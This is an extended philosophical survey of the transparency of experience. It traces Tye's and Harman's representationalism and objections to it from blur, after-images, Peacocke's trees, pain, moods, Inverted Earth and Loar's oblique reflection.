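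Tye compares the senses to a speedometer to explain how a person could represent a colour that nothing has. If mechanics disconnect a car's wheels and test its speedometer artificially, it can read 60 miles an hour when nothing is going at that speed. According to a simple tracking account, a state represents that something is the case if, in the conditions the state was designed for, it occurs when and only when that is the case, and because it is. In those conditions the speedometer would read 60 only if the car were going at 60, so during the test it misrepresents the speed. Tye thinks of the senses as natural instruments, and says that a visual state can likewise represent red when nothing red is present. He accepts that the tracking account is too simple, but thinks the general point stands.

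The speedometer shows how something can represent a property in its absence, but Siewert was asking about attending to such a property. A speedometer represents speeds without being aware of them, so Tye needs a further reason to think that a person who hallucinates is aware of the colours their experience represents.

Tye offers an argument using a woman like Jackson's Mary, who has also lived in a black and white room but does not know all the facts about colour. When she comes out, she hallucinates something red next to something orange and something green, and learns that red is more like orange than like green. It seems that she must be aware of the three colours to learn this, and Tye thinks that is the best explanation. The alternative is that she is aware only of the fact that the colours are related in this way, but then we need to explain how she became aware of that fact. She can't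 have seen that a red thing in front of her is more like an orange thing than a green one, because there are no such things in front of her. It's also implausible that she is simply struck by the general truth about everything red, orange and green.

This is a fairly strong argument that she is aware of *something* that can stand in these relations of likeness, but it doesn't show that what she is aware of is uninstantiated. A sense-datum theorist will say that she is aware of three coloured sense-data, and a qualia realist will say three qualia of her experience. On both views, something present really has the qualities she compares. Tye can reject these explanations only if he has already shown that she is not aware of anything mental.

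### From transparency to representationalism

If there are no qualia, something else must explain phenomenal character. Tye argues for representationalism in two steps, and he calls both plausible hypotheses, not proofs. First, if the qualities people find when they introspect are not qualities of their experiences, they are probably qualities that their experiences represent. Second, if those are the only qualities people can be aware of, they probably determine the phenomenal character of the experiences. It would follow that experiences that represent the same qualities must have the same phenomenal character.

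The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the extension to hallucination with two tomatoes. Suppose you are looking at a real red tomato and then hallucinate another just like it to its right. The redness seems exactly the same in both cases. If the redness you are aware of on the left belongs to a tomato and not to your mind, it is natural to say that the redness on the right also belongs to a tomato, although that tomato doesn't exist.

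This makes representationalism attractive, but the encyclopedia points out that the argument also needs the premise that introspection could reveal any further relevant property if there were one. Shoemaker rejected a similar premise. In response to arguments from transparency, he revised his account of qualia so that people are not directly aware of them. Someone with this view can agree with Tye about what introspection reveals and still think that qualia help explain it.

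Stoljar makes a related objection by comparing representationalism with behaviourism. People learn about others' feelings by attending to their behaviour, but it doesn't follow that feelings consist in behaviour, since feelings could also cause it. Similarly, even if people learn about their experiences by attending to the things those experiences represent, it doesn't follow that the experiences consist in representing them. The analogy seems right as a criticism of any quick proof of representationalism. Tye can reply that he is offering representationalism as an explanation, but he then has to compare it with other explanations.

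Averill and Gottlieb, in *Two Theories of Transparency*, argue that Tye also has to assume that experience isn't systematically misleading. Without this assumption, he can't conclude that colours *are* properties of external things from the fact that they *seem* to be. In 2002 he wrote that to convict ordinary visual experience of such massive error was "just not credible". Hallucination is a counterexample to the assumption that experience is never wrong about where these properties are. The weaker assumption that experience is usually right doesn't show where any particular property is. Tye could instead argue that his view best explains why experience is usually right, but projectivists deny that it is usually right about colour, so they don't accept that there is anything to explain.

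Averill and Gottlieb are right that this won't persuade a projectivist. But projectivists, like the sense-datum theorists Harman answered, need to give a reason for distrusting appearances. They usually argue that physical objects can't have colours of the kind people experience, and introspection can do little to settle that dispute. Averill and Gottlieb also point out that unconscious perception can represent red. Tye therefore has to add that a conscious experience is "poised", meaning roughly that it is ready to affect the person's thinking, and his reasons for adding this don't come from transparency.

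### From contents to properties

In the 1990s Tye thought the phenomenal character of an experience was a kind of content. By 2014 a problem about hallucination had led him to think it was a complex of properties instead.

Suppose you see a tomato named Tom. On one view, your experience represents only that *there is* something red, round and bulgy in front of you. Philosophers call this existential content, and its advantage is that a hallucination can have it too. But Tye came to think that it leaves out Tom. Tom is what looks red to you, so whether your experience is accurate should depend on what Tom is like. If the content includes Tom, though, a hallucination with no tomato will have a gap in its content where the tomato should be. Tye held this view for a while and then had doubts about contents with gaps.

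Tye next proposed that the content of an experience is a set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be. When you see Tom, the set contains all the worlds in which Tom is red, round and bulgy. Now suppose you are hallucinating and introduce the name "Tom" for what you seem to see. Since the name doesn't refer to anything, there is no possible world in which Tom is red, and the set is empty. The set is also empty if you hallucinate a cucumber, so the two hallucinations have the same content, although they differ greatly in what they are like. Jeff Speaks had argued in 2009 that experiences which represent different properties must differ in content, and Tye offers such hallucinations as a counterexample. He concludes that the represented properties, not the content, fix phenomenal character.

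| Period | What the content of an experience is | How phenomenal character relates to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | That there is something with certain properties, whether the person sees or hallucinates | It is this content, if the content is poised and does not depend on the person's concepts |
| From about 2006 | It includes the object if the person sees one, and has a gap if they hallucinate | It cannot be the content, since seeing and hallucinating can be alike in character but differ in content |
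| 2009 | The same as in 2006 | It is the complex of represented properties, but experiences with the same content still always share it |
| From about 2010 | A set of possible worlds, which is empty for a hallucination | It is the complex of represented properties, and experiences with the same content can differ in it |

Throughout these changes Tye held that seeing, illusion and hallucination can sometimes have exactly the same phenomenal character. A critic might think he should have reconsidered his theory of content instead. There is some reason to doubt a theory that gives every hallucination the same content, whatever the person seems to see. Existential content avoids this problem but leaves out Tom.

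The new view also has a problem with arrangement. An experience of a red square to the left of a green triangle represents being red, being green, being square, being triangular and being to the left of something. An experience of a red triangle to the left of a green square represents the same properties, but the two experiences are different. Tye replies that they represent different *complexes* of properties. The first experience represents the complex of an x and a y such that x is a red square, y is a green triangle, and x is to the left of y. Following the philosopher Mark Johnston, he calls such complexes "sensible profiles".

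This solves the problem, but it makes the new view look more like the old one. A sensible profile has much the same structure as the claim that there is a red square to the left of a green triangle. The main difference is that the profile includes no claim that anything fits it.

### Is phenomenal character out there in the world?

In 2009 Tye wrote that the phenomenal character of an experience of red "just is red", and that phenomenal character is therefore out there in the world. Speaks (2015), in *Is Phenomenal Character Out There in the World?*, reconstructs the argument from two premises. The first is that when people introspect, they are aware only of properties that their experience represents external things as having. The second is that they are then aware of phenomenal character. If both are true, phenomenal characters must be properties such as redness.

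Tye considers an objection from Speaks about a red pen. If redness is a phenomenal character, then the pen has a phenomenal character. There is something it is like to be anything with a phenomenal character, so there would be something it is like to be the pen. Tye replies that an experience has redness as its phenomenal character by representing redness, not by being red, just as a word can have redness as its meaning without being red. The pen is red but doesn't represent anything, so there is nothing it is like to be a pen.

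Speaks thinks this reply removes the absurdity but also most of the difference between Tye's view and ordinary representationalism. Most representationalists say that the phenomenal character of an experience of red is its property of *representing* red. Tye identifies it with the redness that the experience represents. Both agree that the experience represents red without being red, and that its representing red explains what it is like for the person. Speaks calls Tye's view a notational variant of the standard one. If he is right, whether people are aware of phenomenal character in introspection depends partly on which of the two properties we call "phenomenal character".

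### A veil of perception?

If phenomenal character is just a complex of properties, seeing a tomato and hallucinating one can have exactly the same phenomenal character, and the tomato itself contributes nothing to it. Conscious experience may then seem to stop at the properties, with ordinary objects hidden behind them. This would bring back the veil of perception that critics found in indirect realism.

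Tye answers that a conscious experience involves more than its phenomenal character. Someone who sees a tomato is aware of both the tomato and its properties, and isn't aware of either by being aware of the other. The tomato is part of the experience. Someone who hallucinates a tomato has a different experience with the same phenomenal character, because there is no tomato to be part of it.

This answers the charge that people see tomatoes only indirectly, but it may not satisfy naive realists, many of whom think that the tomato itself matters to what it is like to see it. Tye holds that the tomato could vanish and leave a different experience that felt exactly the same.

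## Blur, after-images, pain and other hard cases, 1983–2019

According to the transparency thesis, we never find a feature of any experience by introspection, so a single clear exception would refute it. Critics have proposed many exceptions, and readers can try most of them for themselves.

### Two trees

Christopher Peacocke described the best-known case in 1983, in the first chapter of *Sense and Content*, which Noe and Thompson reprinted in *Vision and Mind* (2002). Two 10-metre trees stand beside a straight road, one 100 metres away and the other 200. They look the same height, but the nearer tree takes up more of the visual field, about 5.7 degrees from top to bottom compared with about 2.9. No accurate experience could represent the trees as equal in size and also represent one as larger. Peacocke concluded that this difference in the visual field is part of what the experience is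 like, but not part of how it represents the trees.

Millar (2010), in *Peacocke's trees*, defends this conclusion and explains why the obvious replies fail. Apparent size can't consist in representing height, since both trees look equally tall, or in representing distance, since a tall tree and a short one at the same distance also differ in apparent size. No simple combination of height and distance works either, because a tall tree can have the same apparent size as a shorter one that is closer.

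Harman answered that apparent size is a relation between the tree and the place from which someone sees it. If the viewer stands one metre behind a window and traces both trees on the glass, the nearer tree will be 10 centimetres tall and the further one 5. A camera in the same place would record this difference, so there is nothing mental about it. An experience can therefore represent the trees as equal in height and unequal in visual angle without contradiction.

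Peacocke objected that most people have no concept of a visual angle, so their experience can't represent one. Tye replied that a visual state can track the angle even if the person has never heard of angles. His reply is plausible because people can see fine differences between shades of color for which they have no concepts.

Millar has a better objection. If one of a person's eyes is closer to an object than the other, the object has two visual angles but only one apparent size. Closing one eye can leave the apparent size unchanged, which counts against saying that the experience represents the average of the two angles. Millar adds that we can't save the proposal by saying that vision gets the angle wrong whenever people use one eye. Some parts of any scene are visible to only one eye, so vision would then be wrong far too often. The moon is also a problem for the proposal, because it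 looks bigger near the horizon although its visual angle hardly changes.

The first problem is tiny for Peacocke's own trees, because the distance between a person's eyes changes the angle of a tree 100 metres away by less than a hundredth of a degree. For a cup held close to the face, the difference can be more than a degree. Defenders can reply that vision represents angles only roughly, and that the moon illusion is an ordinary mistake about angle. A rough representation can still be accurate, since someone can see that one tree fills more of the view than another without seeing exactly how much more.

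Apparent size might still be something about the trees even if it isn't exactly visual angle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several alternatives. Susanna Schellenberg appeals to properties that objects have relative to the viewer's situation, and David Bourget points out that people see fewer small details of the further tree. William Lycan's proposal, that we see trees by seeing coloured shapes and that the two tree-shapes differ in size, is less convincing. Millar objects that the shapes could be there only if the trees were not, as when someone looks at a painted stage set, so the whole experience could never be accurate.

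When people attend to the apparent size of the nearer tree, they seem to attend to how the tree looks from where they are. Peacocke's and Harman's descriptions both fit this, so the case doesn't show which is right.

### Blurred edges and edges seen blurrily

Blur is harder to explain as a feature of what people see. Boghossian and Velleman (1989), in *Colour as a Secondary Quality*, point out that if you unfocus your eyes, you see things blurrily, but you don't see them *as* blurry. Smith (2007), in *Translucent experiences*, develops the distinction. He uses "fuzzy" for things that have indistinct edges, such as clouds and patches of light on a screen. A person with good eyesight can see those edges clearly. A short-sighted person who takes off their glasses sees the sharp edge of a roof blurrily. When they put the glasses back on, they see the roof better, but it doesn't seem to have changed.

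Dretske replied that "blurry" is how the experience represents the roof, and that an experience doesn't have to be blurry to represent something as blurry. This reply again uses the distinction between vehicle and content, but Smith argues that it misses the point. If blurred vision represented objects as fuzzy, then seeing blurrily would be the accurate way to see a cloud, which is absurd. People who took off their glasses would also be inclined to believe that they were surrounded by fuzzy things, but they actually feel uncertain about what is there.

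Tye's reply is better, because he accepts the distinction. With some tidying by Smith, it gives three cases:

| What happens | What the experience represents about the edge |
|---|---|
| Someone clearly sees a sharp edge | Where the edge is |
| Someone clearly sees a fuzzy edge | That there is no sharp edge anywhere in a certain region |
| Someone sees an edge blurrily | Neither of these, only that the edge is within broad limits |

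On this view, blur is just missing information, and there is no extra feature of the experience for introspection to find. But people also lose information in thick fog, where they can make out little more than an object's shape, and in the corner of the eye, where they see few details. Smith says that things don't look blurred in either case. Tye could answer that fog removes different information, since it weakens contrast as well as hiding detail. That answer works less well for the corner of the eye, where people mainly lose detail.

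Another objection applies even if Tye is right about what blur is. An experience is accurate if things are as it represents them, but nothing about a roof could make the *blur* accurate. So blur isn't a property that the experience represents the roof as having. Yet people notice it and take it to be a fault in their vision, not in the roof. Smith concludes that representationalists can perhaps explain blur, but only by giving up transparency.

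Tye might say that people are aware only *that* they are seeing badly, as the cook was aware that the muffins were ready. But the cook knew this from hearing a timer, and Tye has to explain how people know that they are seeing badly. They can't know it just from finding the roof's edge hard to make out, because that also happens in fog, and people can usually tell fog from blur. The natural explanation is that they are aware of something about how they are seeing.

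This is good evidence against ultra-strong transparency, but it doesn't count against strong transparency. Smith says that people are aware of blur in addition to the things they see. Nobody can attend to the blur without also attending to the roof.

### Seeing double

If you press gently on the side of one eyeball, you can see a line of print twice. Boghossian and Velleman claim that you still can't see the page as having two identical lines on it, even if you try. They conclude that a visual field contains areas of colour that can split in two when nothing in the world seems to.

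A defender of transparency can say that the experience represents two lines but the reader doesn't believe there are two. Crane says something similar about after-images and compares them to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them.

The comparison with the Müller-Lyer illusion isn't perfect, because the lines in the illusion go on looking unequal, whereas Boghossian and Velleman deny that the page even looks as if it has two lines. But someone who didn't know they were seeing double might well think there were two candles on the table, which is what we would expect if double vision represents two things. Blur doesn't mislead people about how many things there are, so the reply is more convincing for double vision than it would be for blur.

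### Colours with nothing there

Boghossian and Velleman argue that you can see an after-image without being under any illusion. After a photographer's flash goes off, for example, a red spot hides the photographer's face. The spot appears in front of the face without seeming to actually be there. They compare it to a coffee stain on a picture, which is on the paper but doesn't depict anything in the scene. They also argue that your experience can't correctly represent anything in the room as red, because nothing there is red in the right place. If it correctly represents the image as red, then images can have colours, which representationalists deny.

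The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the representationalist's answer that after-images *are* illusions. The experience represents a coloured blob at a certain place in the room, and there is no such blob. You aren't fooled, because you know about flashbulbs, but the experience is still inaccurate. Boghossian and Velleman seem to infer from the lack of illusion in the person's judgement that there is none in the experience. Their point about the coffee stain is more persuasive, since the after-image moves when you move your eyes and ordinary objects don't. But a smudge on a pair of glasses moves with the wearer's head, and it is still outside the mind.

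The red spot is an odd example for people who believe in qualia. Crane notes that it is most naturally taken as an object you are aware of, which is the sense-datum theory. Qualia would be properties of your experience, not things in front of you.

The glow that people see when they close their eyes in bright daylight has no definite shape and no obvious distance. Light coming through the eyelids causes it, so a defender of transparency can say that the experience fairly accurately represents light ahead. Phosphenes, the flashes and patches of light that people see when they press on their closed eyes, are like the reading on Tye's disconnected speedometer, because pressure produces a visual state that light normally produces.

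These replies are reasonable, but they make it somewhat harder to defend the positive half of the transparency thesis, that introspection reveals mind-independent objects. It isn't obvious that the glow seems to be outside at all. But this doesn't show that the glow seems to be a feature of the experience, so it doesn't refute the negative half.

### A cube in the hand

Crane asks us to imagine holding a wooden cube and looking at it. We could isolate the feeling of the cube by shutting our eyes, and the sight of it by numbing our hands. Both experiences represent a cube in the hand, but we can easily tell them apart. Crane thinks they differ in mode, the way the person relates to the content, just as believing it will rain differs from hoping it will. He rejects transparency because people can introspect the mode. He is still a representationalist in a broad sense, because he thinks content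 and mode together fix what an experience is like.

The case is similar to Demircioğlu's tile, and Tye can give the same reply, that sight and touch also represent different properties, such as colour and warmth. Bourget offers a further argument for this approach. Someone drinking coffee has a single experience that combines taste, smell and warmth, and Bourget argues that the best explanation of such mixed experiences is that the senses differ in what they represent.

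We would need a visual and a tactile experience that represent exactly the same properties to decide the matter. But seeing a shape always involves seeing some difference in colour or brightness, while feeling it does not. Crane's description is simpler, but the example doesn't prove it right.

### Pain, itches and orgasm

Boghossian and Velleman point out that if you prick your finger on a pin, the silver colour seems to be on the pin, but the pain seems to be in your finger. Following David Armstrong and George Pitcher, representationalists say that the pain experience represents a disturbance in the finger. Tye adds that when he attends to such a pain, he is aware only of his finger and what is going on in it.

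Aydede (2017), in *Is the experience of pain transparent?*, argues against this from the way people talk and think about pain. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If pain is transparent, introspection finds only a condition of the body part that the experience represents, such as a disturbance.
2. In that case, people should have a concept that they apply to this condition just by feeling it, as they apply "red" to tomatoes just by seeing them.
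3. Judgements that use such a concept are false when the thing does not have the property. For example, "that is red" is false of a white wall in red light.
4. "There is a pain in my left arm" is not false when the arm is healthy.
5. People have no other concept that fits the description in step 2.
6. So pain is not transparent.

A common symptom of heart trouble supports the fourth step. Someone whose heart muscle is short of oxygen may feel pain in their left arm, although nothing is wrong with the arm. A doctor who told the patient they were mistaken about the pain and sent them home might be negligent.

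Representationalists can accept this. As Harman suggested, people may use the word "pain" to report the experience, while the experience itself represents a disturbance. But then people should have some other concept for the disturbance, and Aydede thinks they don't. The concept of damage is not that concept, because people can report pains without thinking about damage, and learning what damage is takes more than feeling it.

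The weakest part of the argument is the second step, which comes from Dretske's view that people know about their experiences by reusing the concepts they apply to the world. Someone could reject that view of introspection and still think that pain represents a disturbance. But they would then need another explanation of how people know that they are in pain without being aware of the pain experience. So the argument is stronger against Dretske and Tye's combined view of pain and introspection than against the claim alone that pain represents something.

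Unpleasantness makes a more direct case. Morphine can leave the throbbing of a headache in place while removing its awfulness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that two different systems in the brain are responsible for these. If the throbbing represents what is going on in the head, then the awfulness seems to be something more, which people can introspect. There are three main replies:

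- **It represents something bad.** On this view, which Tye has defended with Brian Cutter, the experience represents the disturbance as bad for the person. Aydede answers that nobody has a plausible account of how a brain state could represent badness, and that it isn't clear that badness is an objective property of the body.
- **It is an instruction.** Colin Klein and Manolo Martínez compare pain to a command. Aydede finds this more promising, but thinks that such theories either have similar problems or aren't fully representationalist. Commands can't be accurate or inaccurate, so they aren't representations in the sense that Harman and Tye need.
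- **It is an effect of the pain.** Lycan thinks that awfulness consists in things like wanting the pain to stop and being unable to ignore it.

Lycan's reply is the most plausible of the three. It appeals only to causes and effects, so a functionalist like Harman could accept it. But it is incompatible with the universal transparency thesis, because it makes the awfulness people notice a feature of their own mental state rather than of their heads.

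Aydede extends the argument to itches and orgasms. He says he has no idea what objective condition of his back an itch there represents. Block had used orgasm as an example of an experience whose feel goes far beyond anything it represents. Tye replied that it does represent things, which is probably true, since people feel an orgasm as happening in their bodies. But to answer Block, Tye has to show that bodily events account for the whole feeling, including the pleasure, and pleasure raises the same problem as the awfulness of pain.

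### Moods

Moods, unlike pains, have no obvious location. Georges Rey wrote that elation, depression and anxiety seem to be overall states of oneself rather than features of things one is aware of. Representationalists have offered three accounts of what moods represent.

Some say moods represent the body. An anxious person may notice a tight chest and a racing heart. These sensations are part of what anxiety is like, but someone who has just run upstairs can have them without feeling anxious.

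Others say that moods represent the world at large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that elation might represent one's surroundings as beautiful and exciting, and that anxiety might represent that something bad is about to happen. Anxiety could represent this even when the anxious person knows that nothing bad is going to happen, just as the Müller-Lyer lines look unequal to people who know they are equal. A better objection is that this content seems to be only a small part of the feeling. Two people could both see the world as full of danger, and one of them might find it thrilling.

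The philosopher Angela Mendelovici has suggested that moods represent properties without attributing them to anything. Anxiety would present something like threat without presenting anything as threatening. This fits how moods seem to have no object. But if the threat doesn't seem to belong to anything outside the person, it is unclear why we should prefer this description to Rey's. The proposal may save representationalism about moods, but it has little support from introspection.

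Aydede thinks his argument about pain also applies to moods. People who say they feel anxious are reporting how they feel, and discovering they are safe doesn't make the report false.

### Inverted Earth

Block's traveller to Inverted Earth, where the sky is yellow and people call it "blue", is a different kind of challenge. What the traveller's experiences represent is supposed to change while what they are like stays the same. To make sure that the traveller notices nothing, scientists do their work while the traveller is unconscious, and they repaint the traveller's skin to match the locals as well as fitting the colour-reversing lenses. According to Block, this is what happens to the traveller's experience of the sky:

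| | On Earth | On arrival | Many years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the sky | Blue | Yellow | Yellow |
| Colour the experience represents | Blue | Blue, wrongly | Yellow, rightly |
| What the experience is like | Like seeing blue on Earth | The same | The same |

Block thinks that what a person's states represent depends partly on their surroundings, so the traveller's experiences will eventually represent the colours that usually cause them. But nothing has happened to change how the sky looks to the traveller. If this is right, representation doesn't determine phenomenal character.

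One reply is that the traveller's words would change meaning but their experiences would still represent blue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few people have pursued this reply. Yet it fits Tye's tracking account, on which a visual state represents whatever it tracks in the conditions it was designed for. The traveller's visual system was not designed for Inverted Earth or for lenses. The drawback is that the traveller will be wrong about the colour of the sky for the rest of their life, however well they adapt.

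Rey and David Chalmers prefer to say that experiences have a second kind of content, which doesn't depend on the surroundings. In Chalmers's version, this content includes the way an experience picks out a colour, which can stay the same when the colour changes. To explain what experiences are like, a representationalist must then describe this way of picking out a colour without mentioning what the experience is like, which may be difficult.

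Dretske, Tye and Lycan have defended the boldest reply, that what it is like to see the sky would change too. They can add that the traveller wouldn't notice, because the contents of the traveller's memories would also have changed. This is consistent, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument from transparency to representationalism, which assumes that introspection would reveal any other relevant features of experience. Someone who makes this reply has to admit that the look of the whole sky could change from blue to yellow without introspection revealing any difference.

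Block's Inverted Earth case challenges what Tye wanted to infer from transparency, but it isn't a counterexample to the transparency thesis itself. At every stage, the traveller who attends to their experience finds only a coloured sky.

### How far the exceptions reach

Blur is the strongest of these cases against transparency, because it occurs in vision, where the thesis is most plausible. If people are aware of blur as a fault in their own seeing, ultra-strong transparency is false even for looking at trees and roofs. The unpleasantness of pain also refutes the universal thesis, and moods probably do too, but a defender can respond by limiting the thesis to perception. This would barely affect Harman's argument about Eloise and her tree. It would weaken Tye's position much more, because he wants representation to explain what every experience is like, and he could no longer appeal to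 transparency to explain headaches and gloom. Apparent size, double vision, after-images and the cube don't settle anything by themselves, since both sides can describe what people find when they try them.

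## Which theories of perception transparency supports, 2002–2026

Harman and Tye used transparency to argue against qualia and for representationalism. By the 2000s, naive realists were also citing it as evidence for their view, as were some philosophers who think what an experience is like depends only on what goes on inside the perceiver. These views conflict, so their defenders can't all be right about what transparency supports.

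In *The Argument from Diaphanousness*, Stoljar identifies a claim that several theories of perception share. According to this "relational thesis", the things a person is related to in having an experience wholly determine its phenomenal character. For a naive realist these things are objects such as trees and tables, for a sense-datum theorist sense-data, and for many representationalists propositions or properties. Someone who looks for an experience and finds only its objects will naturally be drawn to the relational thesis, but the thesis leaves open what those objects are.

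Stoljar himself rejects the thesis because of the case of a person who sees a scene and also imagines it exactly. He counts the inclination to believe what one sees as part of what seeing is like, so he thinks the two experiences can have the same objects but differ in phenomenal character. A defender of the thesis could reply that the inclination is an effect of the experience, not part of what it is like.

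### Three grades of transparency

Kind originally distinguished only strong and weak transparency. Her strong claim is that people can attend to an experience only by attending to what it represents. Bordini points out that two incompatible views fit this claim. On the first, ultra-strong transparency, introspection reveals only what the experience represents. On the second, which keeps the name "strong transparency", introspection also reveals other features of the experience, but people can't attend to them separately. On weak transparency, people can attend to these features separately, perhaps with difficulty.

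A comparison with music helps explain strong transparency. The tempo of a tune isn't one of its notes, but a listener can attend to it only by listening to the notes.

Charles Siewert accepts strong transparency. You attend less to a vase when you turn your attention to a lamp, but not when you turn it to how the vase looks to you. Siewert concludes that attending to an experience is a different kind of activity from shifting attention between visible things.

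Matthew Soteriou also defends strong transparency, using the visual field as his example. Someone looking straight ahead at a busy street sees cars appear on one side and disappear on the other. The cars change, but the limits of what the person can see stay the same. The person can't stare at these limits as they can at a car, and the limits aren't part of the street, which continues beyond them. Soteriou therefore takes them to be features of the seeing, which people notice by reflecting on the things they see. Tye could reply that the person is aware only *that* they can't see any further, but he would still have to explain how they know this about their own seeing from the look of the cars alone.

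Kind thinks that only the weak claim is true, and she has an argument from the metaphor of transparency. A window is transparent, yet people can look at the glass as well as through it, for instance by tilting their heads until it catches the light. So even if experience is transparent, it doesn't follow that nobody can attend to it. Tye can reply that experience differs from glass in this respect. A pane of glass is another visible thing in front of the viewer, but when he tries to switch his attention from an apple to his experience of it, he finds nothing that corresponds to tilting his head.

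Since the metaphor can't settle this dispute, Kind has to rely on cases such as blur and phosphenes, which count more clearly against ultra-strong transparency than against strong transparency. But she doesn't need to establish the weak claim to block the argument for representationalism, because strong transparency also implies that experiences have features we can introspect besides what they are experiences of.

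### Where things seem to be and where they are

Gow (2016), in *The Limitations of Perceptual Transparency*, distinguishes two claims. Perception is *phenomenologically* transparent if all the properties that perceivers are aware of seem to be outside them, and *metaphysically* transparent if all these properties really are outside them. Introspection can support only the first claim, just as attending more carefully to where a ventriloquist's voice seems to come from won't reveal where it really comes from. Most philosophers who appeal to transparency need the second claim.

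Neither claim implies the other. Colours might seem to be on trees without being there. A property might be external without seeming so, as some philosophers would say of the colours of phosphenes.

In *Everything is Clear*, Gow argues that all perceptual experiences are phenomenologically transparent, including phosphenes, and that people regard phosphenes as internal only because of what they have learned about them. People with a detached retina see flashes with their eyes open, and at first they invariably take the flashes to be outside themselves. This is good evidence that those flashes seem external, but it doesn't show that the dim patches people see with their eyes closed do too.

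Gow accepts much of what Harman and Tye report but thinks it gives no support to their theory. In her view, their opponents have conceded too much by looking for an inner quality in addition to the colours that seem to be outside. They could instead say that *seeming* to be aware of external properties just is being aware of features of one's experience. The green that seems to be on the tree would then itself be a feature of the experience.

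In 2019 Aydede drew a similar distinction, which Bordini compares with Gow's. Aydede thinks introspection supports two claims. The first is that the qualities people are aware of in perception all appear to belong to things outside the mind, including parts of the body. The second is that if experiences do have intrinsic qualities, it seems impossible to attend to them without attending to the qualities that things appear to have. Because the second claim is conditional, people can accept it whether or not they believe in qualia. Aydede thinks Harman and Tye went beyond both claims when they said that experiences have no introspectible features except what they represent.

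### From attending to things to denying qualia

Stoljar finds a gap at a different point. He divides the argument against qualia into three stages:

1. People who try to attend to intrinsic features of their experience find only features of the tree.
2. So in introspection, people become aware of intrinsic features of their experiences *by* attending to the things those experiences represent.
3. So in introspection, people are not directly aware of intrinsic features of their experiences.

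A qualia realist has to deny the third claim but can accept the second. The third follows from the second only with the further premise that people are never directly aware of something they become aware of by attending to something else.

One of Stoljar's several reasons for doubting this premise concerns the word "by". He thinks that if awareness of one thing is indirect because it depends on awareness of another, both should be the same sort of awareness. Seeing a man by seeing his coat might qualify. But a person introspects their experience of a filing cabinet by looking at the cabinet, and he thinks it makes no sense to talk of introspecting the cabinet itself.

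Stoljar is probably right that the inference fails. For example, someone who remembers an appointment by looking at a string tied around their finger still remembers the appointment itself. Tye can avoid the problem by rejecting the second claim, since he denies that people are aware of any features of their experiences. But then he can't use this argument to establish that denial.

### Loar's second way of attending

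In *Transparent Experience and the Availability of Qualia* (2002), Loar accepts that normal visual experience is transparent but thinks that people can still discern qualia. He argues that people can attend to an experience in two ways. In *transparent reflection*, they note what the experience is of. In *oblique reflection*, they imagine the experience staying the same while its objects change or disappear, and they attend to what is left.

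In Loar's first example, psychologists show you a lemon and then give you a hallucination that you can't tell apart from seeing it. If you know what has happened, you will judge that the first lemon is real and that there is no second one. The experiences still seem exactly alike, but this can't be because two lemons are alike, since there is only one. Loar concludes that both experiences purport to be of something, and that this shared feature doesn't depend on any lemon.

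He then removes the colour. Suppose you are looking at a wall that fills your whole view, while someone on Inverted Earth has an exactly similar experience of a wall with a different surface colour. The colour they represent can't be what the two experiences share. Finally, Loar imagines a brain that has always been isolated from the world but whose experiences are just like yours. He thinks its experiences don't even represent shapes, because it has never had the right connections to anything with a shape.

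Loar calls what remains "intentional qualia". They differ from the qualia Block defends, because Loar can't find any visual quality that doesn't seem to point beyond itself.

A representationalist could object that Loar finds these qualia only by assuming that representation depends on surroundings. Someone who rejects that assumption could say that the isolated brain does represent shapes, and that it shares this with you. Loar answers that people can discern the constant element whatever theory they hold, and that they need the theory only to identify what it is. But he thereby concedes that introspection alone doesn't show that this element is a non-relational quality rather than a represented shape.

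It is also unclear whether people who reflect obliquely attend to anything new. Loar says that the experience seems the same, or almost the same, as in transparent reflection. The main change is in how the person thinks about it. Tye could say that the person has become aware *that* they might have had this experience without a lemon, and learned this while attending to how a lemon looks.

Bordini classes Loar as a defender of weak transparency. For vision, the main positions on Bordini's map look roughly like this:

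| Position | What introspection can reveal | Which properties seem to be outside | Which properties are outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harman and Tye | Only what the experience is of | All | All |
| Soteriou and other naive realists | Other features too, but not on their own | All or some | At least some |
| Many phenomenal intentionality theorists | Only what the experience is of | All | Probably none |
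| Siewert and Aydede | Other features too, but not on their own | All or some | Probably none |
| Loar | Other features too, on their own | All | Probably none |
| Block and Kind | Other features too, on their own | Some | Probably none |

The last column says "probably" because these philosophers don't always take an explicit position. Phenomenal intentionality theorists think that experiences represent things because of their phenomenal character, not the other way round. Many of them agree with Harman and Tye about what introspection finds, but think that phenomenal character depends only on what is inside the perceiver. So even ultra-strong transparency doesn't imply that phenomenal character depends on external things.

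### Naive realism and visualising

Martin (2002), in *The Transparency of Experience*, treats transparency mainly as a challenge to sense-datum theorists. If people are aware of sense-data, why do their experiences seem to be about things that don't depend on the mind? Naive realists have a simple answer for ordinary seeing, which is that the tree seems to be there because it is part of the experience. But representationalists can also explain how the tree seems, by saying that the experience represents a tree. To decide between the two theories, Martin turned to visual imagination. As Dorsch (2010), in *Transparency and imagining seeing*, reconstructs it, his argument starts from three claims that can't all be true:

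1. Visualising a tree is not neutral about whether there is a tree in the imagined situation.
2. At least sometimes, visualising a tree consists in imagining a visual experience of one.
3. Imagining a visual experience of a tree is neutral about whether there is a tree in the imagined situation.

Timothy Williamson's example of a falling rock supports the first claim. A walker in the mountains sees a rock slide into a bush and wonders where it would otherwise have ended up. The walker visualises the rock bouncing down the slope without the bush and learns that it would have landed in the lake. This method works only if the visualised rock and lake belong to the imagined situation.

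Tyler Burge has suggested that the mental image itself is neutral, and that the walker adds the supposition that things are as the image shows them. Dorsch replies on Martin's behalf with an example. From a distance you seem to see a friend. When you get closer, your experience no longer commits you to your friend's being there, but you find a wax figure instead. If visualising were neutral, we should likewise expect to find a substitute for the tree, such as an inner picture, and we don't. This reply is not conclusive, because a desire for an ice cream is neutral about whether there is any, and people who want one don't find a substitute for it in their minds.

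Many representationalists have a reason to accept the third claim, because they think the same experience could occur in a hallucination. Imagining the experience therefore seems to leave open whether there is a tree. Martin rejects the third claim. If a tree is part of the experience of seeing one, then someone who imagines that experience imagines a tree. Byrne (2007), in *Topics in the Philosophy of Mind*, objects that people can imagine a tiger without imagining its kidneys, so someone might also imagine an experience without imagining everything that is part of it. A naive realist can answer that the tree, unlike the tiger's kidneys, is not a hidden part.

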